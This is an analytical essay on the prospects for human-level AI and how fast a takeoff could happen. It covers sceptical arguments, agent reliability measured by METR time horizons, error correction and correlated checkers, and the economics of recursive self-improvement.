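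Machine learning adjusts a model to do well on past cases. Success on those cases guarantees success on future ones only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition because they are non-ergodic.

The gambling example shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. Two numbers and a coin toss describe it completely, and a learner could estimate both numbers from a few hundred rounds, because the odds stay the same while the gambler's wealth changes. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone isn't the obstacle, and they need a separate reason to think that real systems can't be modelled. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will fail.

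Rapaport finds the same gap in the book, which shows at most that no known method can fully model complex systems but concludes that no method ever could. By contrast, Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and appeal partly to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that the book cites a textbook on complex systems that describes them as algorithmic.

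He also rejects the premise about emulation, arguing that an AI only has to fall within the range of human ability and that people also act on incomplete models of the world. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answered in 2023 that the cars should be judged by their total number of serious accidents, even if they introduce new kinds. Waymo's record, with fewer crashes overall but some unusual mistakes, fits his answer well.

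As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical, but they argue that no one could obtain the model needed to copy it, which would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to training a network, because the engineers never write down a model of the brain. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a blog post by a non-specialist, points out that people built the internet and the global economy without being able to model them accurately. A reader replied that the real obstacle is the lack of training data that represents human behaviour in all its variety. This version of the argument is stronger, but it makes the question an empirical one about how well systems handle cases unlike their training data.

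Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests using new, withheld and continually renewed material will show that machines can't cope with what was absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test because its games are unfamiliar. Scores on it rose steeply during 2026, so the evidence so far counts against the prediction.

Their criticism of older benchmarks is better founded. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, uses public code that models had probably seen in training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated models' ability, though they accept that faulty benchmarks don't prove human-level AI impossible. Leaked answers would inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they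 are.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that a suitable program therefore exists, but claim that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

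They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw error-free examples of situations and human responses from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and can use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program *A*, within a size limit, that meets a very low standard:

$$P_A-\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}\ \ge\ \epsilon(n)$$

$P_A$ is the chance that the program responds to a random situation *s*, described in up to *n* bits, with something a person might do. *B* contains every possible behaviour and $B_s$ only the human-like ones for that situation, so $|B_s|/|B|$ is the success rate of random guessing. The program only has to beat that rate by a small margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can shrink as situations get more complex, but not faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

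The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. A solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels. Either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must determine which. Suppose a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task exists. The solver could run it on the examples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat a coin toss, a short program that predicts every label must exist. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so no fast method for the task can exist.

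*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in the proof. The examples in Hirahara's problem can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is far more orderly; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's problem. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution, which computer scientists already knew.

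He also shows that the same proof would imply that labeling the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, even though neural networks learned to classify that large collection in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They could try cases in which people carry out complicated algorithms, but people use pen and paper for these, and the task gets easier if the training data include the written steps. A repair would probably also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some patterns and bad at others. Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable,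 and nobody else has proved it either.

Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing AI systems must fall short of even the low standard they set. That is hard to believe of chatbots, which usually answer an ordinary question with something a person might have said, whereas random text almost never does. The researchers would reply that this only works in simple situations. But their theorem describes how the difficulty grows without specifying how complex a situation must be before learning becomes infeasible, so it gives no figure to check against any particular system. Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their minds, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

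In his later paper, Guerzhoy takes the argument from evolution further. If no feasible physical process could produce creatures with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This doesn't refute the theorem directly, because evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. Children are a closer comparison, since they learn to behave like people from a few years of examples. They do so with the help of inherited biases, which suggests that the right biases can make the problem manageable.

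### Marcus, Mitchell and LeCun on language models

Many sceptics within AI research make the weaker claim that language models lack something other machines could have. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments depend on learnability, which is whether training on a feasible amount of data would find the right weights. Such weights probably exist, because mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs.

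LeCun's main argument is of this kind. He holds that human-level intelligence requires a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the effects of an action, and that text is too poor a source for learning one. His separate argument about compounding errors concerns long tasks. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. He left Meta at the end of that year to found a company that builds world models, and in early 2026 he was still saying that language models can't truly reason or plan.

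Marcus agrees about world models. In a 2025 essay he gave the example of chess, where language models can recite the rules and still make illegal moves. He wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell focuses on abstraction, the ability to grasp a concept and apply it to new cases. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave models puzzles with coloured grids, each built around a simple concept such as "inside" or "on top of", and asked for the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles came as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features much more often than people's did. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy fell sharply, though the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' capacity for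 abstraction with text and underestimate it with images.

These critics have been most clearly wrong when they named something a language model could never do. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, models were answering that question correctly. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 and the steep rise in time horizons that followed.

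Their predictions about reliability have been more accurate. At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that AI agents would be heavily promoted that year but far from reliable outside narrow uses, and that human-level AI would not arrive. Both forecasts held up, and Princeton's tests found agents inconsistent on open-ended tasks well into 2026. In December 2025 he predicted that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027 either.

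Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. That looks much closer since the ARC-AGI-3 results, although the games in that benchmark are far simpler than commercial ones. Another is to write a book of Pulitzer quality with little human help, which can't be scored automatically.

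These critics' view is getting harder to test, because agents already combine a language model with ordinary programs. Marcus has argued that models which write and run code are a step towards the hybrid systems he favours. If such agents become robust, his opponents will credit the language models, while he can credit the symbolic programs. That dispute hardly matters to the takeoff debate, because the agents would be robust either way.

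### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is at least as skeptical of language models as LeCun. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, however much developers improve them. Yet he expects a sharper takeoff than most people who believe in language models do.

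He argues that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used it, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered, and that language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

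If he is right, a new method could overtake language models very quickly. He guesses that training a human-level system of the new kind would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. After the method first looks impressive, he expects it to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. By his account, the figure for the same step in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast progress, is millions of person-years. On his estimate, takeoff would be sudden even without recursive self-improvement. He tentatively puts human-level AI 5 to 25 years away.

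The obvious reply is that if such a method existed, somebody would already have found it, or at least a weaker but still profitable version. Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff assumes this. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but points to Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, which could have been invented years earlier. Another reply is that language-model agents will discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts this, but says it would hardly change his concerns about what happens afterwards.

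The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence for Byrnes's numbers. A small genome limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but not how long people would need to find that design or how much experience a copy would need before it was useful. A human brain needs about twenty years and a great deal of teaching. Byrnes offers his figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess.

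His position still exposes a weakness in the robustness objection. Suppose language models are brittle because they lack a single ingredient that brains have. Discovering it would make machines robust, and if it also took little compute to use, takeoff could follow almost at once. The brittleness of language models would then have delayed human-level AI without slowing the takeoff. A sceptic who infers a slow takeoff from doubts about language models also has to argue that their successor will arrive gradually or need a lot of work.

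### What each position predicts

| Position | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is permanent (Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues) | No method, old or new, will match people across open-ended situations | Any machine that stays competent on continually renewed, unfamiliar tasks |
| Language models need replacing or supplementing (Marcus, LeCun) | Systems with explicit world models or symbolic reasoning will overtake pure language models | Language models that become robust through more training alone |
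| A brain-like method will arrive suddenly (Byrnes) | A small team with little computing power will go from unimpressive results to superhuman AI | A gradual rise to superhuman AI, from language models or anything else |
| The gap is closing (those who extrapolate present trends) | Language-model agents will keep improving on messy work without a new paradigm | Several years in which benchmark scores rise but reliability on messy work doesn't |

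Mitchell isn't in the table because her claims are mostly about how to test models and what the tests show so far. The evidence is strongest against the claim that the gap is permanent, because the proofs offered for that claim are incomplete and machines keep improving on tasks that were new to them. It helps less in choosing among the other three views. Byrnes's view is especially hard to test in advance, because he expects the new method to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superhuman. Steady progress by language models until then is therefore no evidence against a sudden takeoff later.

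## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds dependable, but a long job can have hundreds of steps. Suppose a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, one mistake anywhere ruins the job, and mistakes are independent of each other. The agent's chance of finishing the job is then

$$P=\underbrace{p\times p\times\dots\times p}_{n}=p^n$$

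At *p* = 0.99 this is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and about 0.004% for a thousand.

In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun used this formula against language models. He supposed that each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model can't recover. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. He concluded that nobody could fix this without redesigning the models.

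The same formula also gives sceptics a problem. The number of steps at which the agent's chance of success falls to *s* is

$$n_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}\approx\frac{\ln(1/s)}{1-p}$$

An agent with *p* = 0.99 has even odds of completing 69 steps without an error. At 0.999 the number of steps rises to 693, and at 0.9999 to about 6,900. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a nearly solved problem, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing. The formula can't settle the dispute about takeoff, because it doesn't predict how fast *p* will rise.

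The assumptions behind $p^n$ are also doubtful, and they can make it too optimistic or too pessimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them turn after turn to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but the models' accuracy on each step still fell as the steps went on, partly because they made new mistakes more often when their input contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer largely removed it. When earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, $p^n$ is too optimistic.

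LeCun's formula is much too pessimistic when applied to tokens. Under it, a model that gets nine in ten 5,000-token answers right can make a fatal mistake on only about one token in 47,000. It is more plausible that most tokens carry little risk, since many wordings are equally good, and that a model which has written something false can notice and correct it a few lines later. The argument works better for an agent's decisions, such as which file to change or which result to trust, because there are fewer of them and each matters more.

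### Ord's half-life

It is hard to say how many steps a real job has. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord avoided the problem by using time instead. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life:

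$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}\qquad\qquad\frac{T_q}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

Here $T_q$ is the longest task the agent completes with probability *q*. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how long a user who needs high reliability will have to wait. The last two columns below give this wait for two speeds of progress, measured from when an agent reaches a given task length at 50% success to when a later agent reaches the same length at the higher success rate.

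| Success required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

If Ord's model is right and the trend continues, unreliability only delays the use of AI for long tasks. A two-year delay in reaching 99% reliability matters a good deal for planning a business, but less for judging whether human-level AI will arrive in this decade or in fifty years.

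Ord found that his curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, where his curve predicted 0.32, which he thought was close enough given the noise in the data.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

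A constant hazard fits newer models less well. After a correction in March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR reported 1 hour 16 minutes after an adjustment for noise that it said had added 9%, so its standard estimate was about 1 hour 10 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives METR's 80% figure as 3 hours 6 minutes, while a chart that Naam reproduces shows about 4 hours. The row for Claude Opus 4.5 uses METR's first estimate, which METR later revised.

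| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon reported | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

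A low ratio means that the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If two models have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower ratio fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on very long ones. The one with the higher ratio is better for someone who wants to hand over an hour's work without checking it. Mythos Preview may have a higher ratio than Opus 4.6, but we can't tell, because we have only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. If that horizon were 32 hours, the two models would have the same ratio.

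Some of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve, which assumes that models almost never fail very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few of them, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

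Noise in the human times has a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that look longest are likely to be overestimates. A rough correction cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises the 80% horizon only slightly, which gives a ratio of 0.17. That ratio is still about half what Ord's model predicts, so the gap is probably real but smaller than it appears in the raw figures.

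These corrections mostly lower the widely reported 50% figure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus instead objects that reliability has been the main problem with these systems and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it at all. He adds that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to separate the best models if METR required 80% or 95% success.

He is right that 50% is a low bar, but the 80% horizon has also risen quickly, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 3 hours for Mythos Preview 14 months later. That is a doubling about every four months. METR changed its tasks in between and corrected a mistake that had been lowering 80% horizons, so the true rate may be somewhat slower. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6, which had jumped above the trend at 50%, was almost exactly on it at 80%, so the 80% series may be the better guide to progress.

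The 80% horizon has also grown faster than forecasters expected. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to predict the best 80% horizon at the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview almost reached that before the survey closed. The median specialist gave even odds of an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from 3 hours to 8 in less than six months, so both forecasts imply either a sharp slowdown or some difficulty that the trend doesn't yet show.

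Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of the 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. For Opus 4.6, it would be about 10 minutes if the chance of failure per minute were constant, but METR's curve implies about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. So neither sceptics nor believers can show whether 99% reliability on hour-long work is two years or decades away.

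### Whether agents get steadier as they go

In early 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change during a task:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The number *s* sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He took the lower human figure as a sign that people correct their errors better, since a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but κ showed no clear link with size, which suggests that scale alone may not make models better at recovering from errors.

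In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A κ of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, which is closer to the recent figures than the 0.32 implied by a constant hazard. He had already noticed that people had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, yet still succeeded on more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks. He wrote that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at twelve hours. By his own rule that doubling the length squares the chance of success, the prediction should be about 0.4%, so the human data differ from a constant hazard even more than he said.

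All this assumes that the shape of the curve across tasks shows how the hazard changes within a task, but it may not. An agent could have a constant hazard on every task, but a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It would complete 73% of one-hour tasks. If its overall hazard were constant, it would complete 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it would actually complete 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The pooled results would therefore show a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote and suggested that mixing people of different skill could distort the human curve in the same way.

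Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of METR's kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during the task. Repeated runs can help show how the hazard changes. If it is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without failure. If it falls, the two-hour success is more likely, because the second hour of that run is safer than the first.

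METR's records are evidence against a falling hazard. Zhao finds that the five leading models in METR's original suite were more likely to complete two tasks of a given length than one task twice as long. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, compares the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in one run with the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. The four-run length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. On METR's newer suite, Zhao's result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and no model shows clear evidence of a falling hazard on either suite.

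Taken literally, this would mean that agents become more error-prone as a task goes on. The alternative explanation is that the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine, so an agent finds some tasks that take a human two hours easy and others impossible. I find no experiment in METR's data that could distinguish between these explanations, because METR never ran the same task at several lengths.

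But the second explanation has more support. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that failed mainly through random slips would have more sets with both successes and failures.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* goes further and drops the chain of steps altogether. It treats a task like an opponent in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. A longer task is a stronger opponent, and a model's chance of beating it is

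$$P=\frac{h^{\beta}}{h^{\beta}+t^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *t* is the task's length and β sets how much length matters. This is METR's curve in another form, and it fits about as well as Ord's. If it describes what is going on, agents fail long tasks mostly because those tasks contain something too hard for them, and $p^n$ is the wrong formula for the problem.

The success rates that OpenAI estimated for its own research tasks also fit a constant hazard badly. With a constant hazard, October's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply 21% (46% squared) on tasks twice as long, but the agents managed 35%. The same calculation for March gives 5%, but the agents managed 13%. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Mixing easy and hard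 work like this makes the success rate fall more slowly with task length, even if the hazard within each task is constant.

A flat curve also means more failures on short tasks. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about 9 minutes. These times are much shorter than the benchmark horizons, and they support the sceptic's view of current agents. But they don't support the idea that small errors inevitably add up, because agents that made errors at a constant rate would do worse on long tasks than these agents do.

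### Noticing and undoing errors

Hamilton uses Peto's paradox, a puzzle about cancer, as an analogy for long tasks. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, and any of them might turn cancerous, but whales don't get cancer a thousand times as often. The probable explanation is that large, long-lived animals evolved better ways to suppress errors.

The arithmetic for an agent is simple. If it makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of its steps and repairs a fraction *c* of those mistakes before they do harm, its chance of finishing is

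$$P=\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.9, one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake, so the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps without one, compared with 69 steps if it corrected nothing. Catching nine in ten mistakes helps as much as making a tenth as many, and it may be easier. Human reliability seems to depend heavily on this kind of correction.

An outside check helps even more if the agent can retry. Without checks, an agent with *p* = 0.99 finishes a 690-step job about once in a thousand attempts. If the job is split into ten stages of 69 steps, with a test after each, the agent passes a stage about half the time, so it needs about two attempts per stage on average. If the test is perfect, the agent eventually finishes the job, taking about twice as many steps on average as a single run.

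The quality of the test matters a great deal, though. If it passes 10% of the bad attempts, about one accepted stage in eleven contains a mistake, and the finished job is correct only 39% of the time. If it passes 1% of them, the job is correct 90% of the time. With a weak test, the chance of success therefore falls as $p^n$ again, where $p$ is now the chance that an accepted stage is correct and $n$ is the number of stages.

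This method suits software well because automatic tests run quickly and programmers can restore earlier versions of the code. It works less well when nobody can write a good test, as with choosing a research question, or when a step can't be undone, as with deleting a production database that has no backup. People can check what programs can't, but their time is expensive.

### Voting, and errors that checkers share

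Redundancy is another way to get reliable results from unreliable parts. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in lectures he gave in 1952, when computers used vacuum tubes that often failed. Suppose three copies of a signal are each wrong with probability η, independently of one another, and a voting device passes on whatever the majority says. The device itself errs with probability ε. The new signal is wrong with probability

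$$\eta'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

The term $3\eta^2-2\eta^3$ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If ε is 1%, repeated rounds of voting hold the error at about 1.03%, however long the calculation runs. Without voting, a signal passing through 69 such devices in a row would be corrupted at least once about half the time. Voting keeps errors under control as long as ε is below one sixth. Von Neumann carried each signal on a large bundle of wires to keep the copies sufficiently independent.

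His result refutes any general claim that a long process built from fallible steps must fail. Its weak point for AI is independence. Three independent checkers who are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority with probability

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=97.2\%$$

Now suppose that half of each checker's errors are shared by all three. In 5% of cases, all three are wrong. In the other 95%, each is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, and the majority is right 99.2% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in about 94% of cases, so the shared errors remove about 40% of the benefit of voting. Adding more checkers of the same kind could not raise the majority's accuracy above 95%.

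Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. A likely reason is that companies use much the same training text and methods.

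People's errors are not independent either. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately. They found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. But human reviewers and models have different blind spots, so a human check can catch errors that yet another model would miss.

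Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. METR's repeated runs were unanimous 83% of the time, so a vote among them would usually give the same result as the first run.

### Whether failures become more erratic

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks what kind of errors models make as they become more capable and their tasks become harder. It divides error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

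Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers average 10. Error-incoherence, the study's term for the share of error that comes from variance, is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

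The study found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became, even after allowing for task difficulty. Greater size didn't reliably reduce this incoherence. In several tests larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones, and in an artificial setting variance came to dominate as models grew. Larger models could still make fewer errors overall, with a larger share of them erratic, if their bias shrank faster than their variance. According to the study, failures of this kind are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

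This is compatible with METR's unanimous runs, which suggest that models fail consistently, because the two findings use different measures. METR records only whether a run passed, so an agent that breaks a program in six different ways on six attempts counts as perfectly consistent, even though it could be highly incoherent by the other measure.

Erratic errors are easier to detect than systematic ones. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, repeated runs will agree and nothing will look wrong. If it fails in a different way each time, the runs will disagree, and a checker will have reason to suspect an error even when none of the answers is right. This only works if there are enough resources to run the task more than once and the answers are simple enough to compare. Two 40-page research plans, for example, can differ on every page and both be good.

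## How self-improvement could produce a fast takeoff

AI agents can already do part of the work of AI research, though they still fail on many long tasks. If they come to do nearly all of it, the speed of takeoff depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes, which Good did not specify. The rounds get shorter only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down.

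### The growth equation

Let *A* be the quality of AI software. It doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an equally able system, or when some other improvement is just as useful. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. A standard equation from the economics of innovation gives the growth rate of *A* as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=k\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $\dot A$ is the rise in *A* per unit of time, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by only about 40%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, doubling the software's quality halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers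 can improve it.

While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as good supplies twice the labour, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth then speeds up only if the returns to research, $r=\lambda/\beta$, exceed 1. Each doubling of software quality takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table compares three cases with β = 1. In the last, labour supplies only half of the research input and a fixed amount of computing power for experiments supplies the other half, which cuts labour's exponent from 1.2 to 0.6.

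| Case | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.2 | 1.2 | 13% less time | 5.8 |
| λ = 0.7 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 |
| λ = 1.2, labour at half weight, experiment compute fixed | 0.6 | 32% longer | 47 |

If each doubling of software quality takes 13% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about eight times the length of the first, so the equation predicts infinite quality on a definite date, which is impossible. Software must have a ceiling, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform like an expert, and improvements get much harder to find near that ceiling. Each new system also takes time to train, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. The equation describes growth until one of these limits slows it, and it doesn't show how far away they are.

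A value of *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take almost three years. And the same *r* can produce very different speeds. If labour's exponent were 0.3 and β were 0.25, *r* would again be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 3% less time than the last.

### Estimates of *r*

When software improves at a steady rate, *r* is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts both at a tripling each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. It also lists other estimates of software progress. If research effort triples each year, an improvement of 2.5 times a year implies an *r* of about 0.8, and one of ten times a year implies about 2.1. Published estimates of software progress therefore don't settle whether *r* is above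 or below the threshold.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson from the research group Forethought, argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. A later Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates the speed and size of the result. It starts with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, and adjusts that figure in five steps.

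| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's figure) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get bigger computers, with new easy discoveries to make on them | 1.7 |
| Returns would worsen by 2030 as software improves | 1.2 |

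Davidson and Houlden's final median estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they give a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at least initially. The median depends heavily on the first adjustment. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2. If they had used 1.7, the final estimate would have been almost exactly 1.

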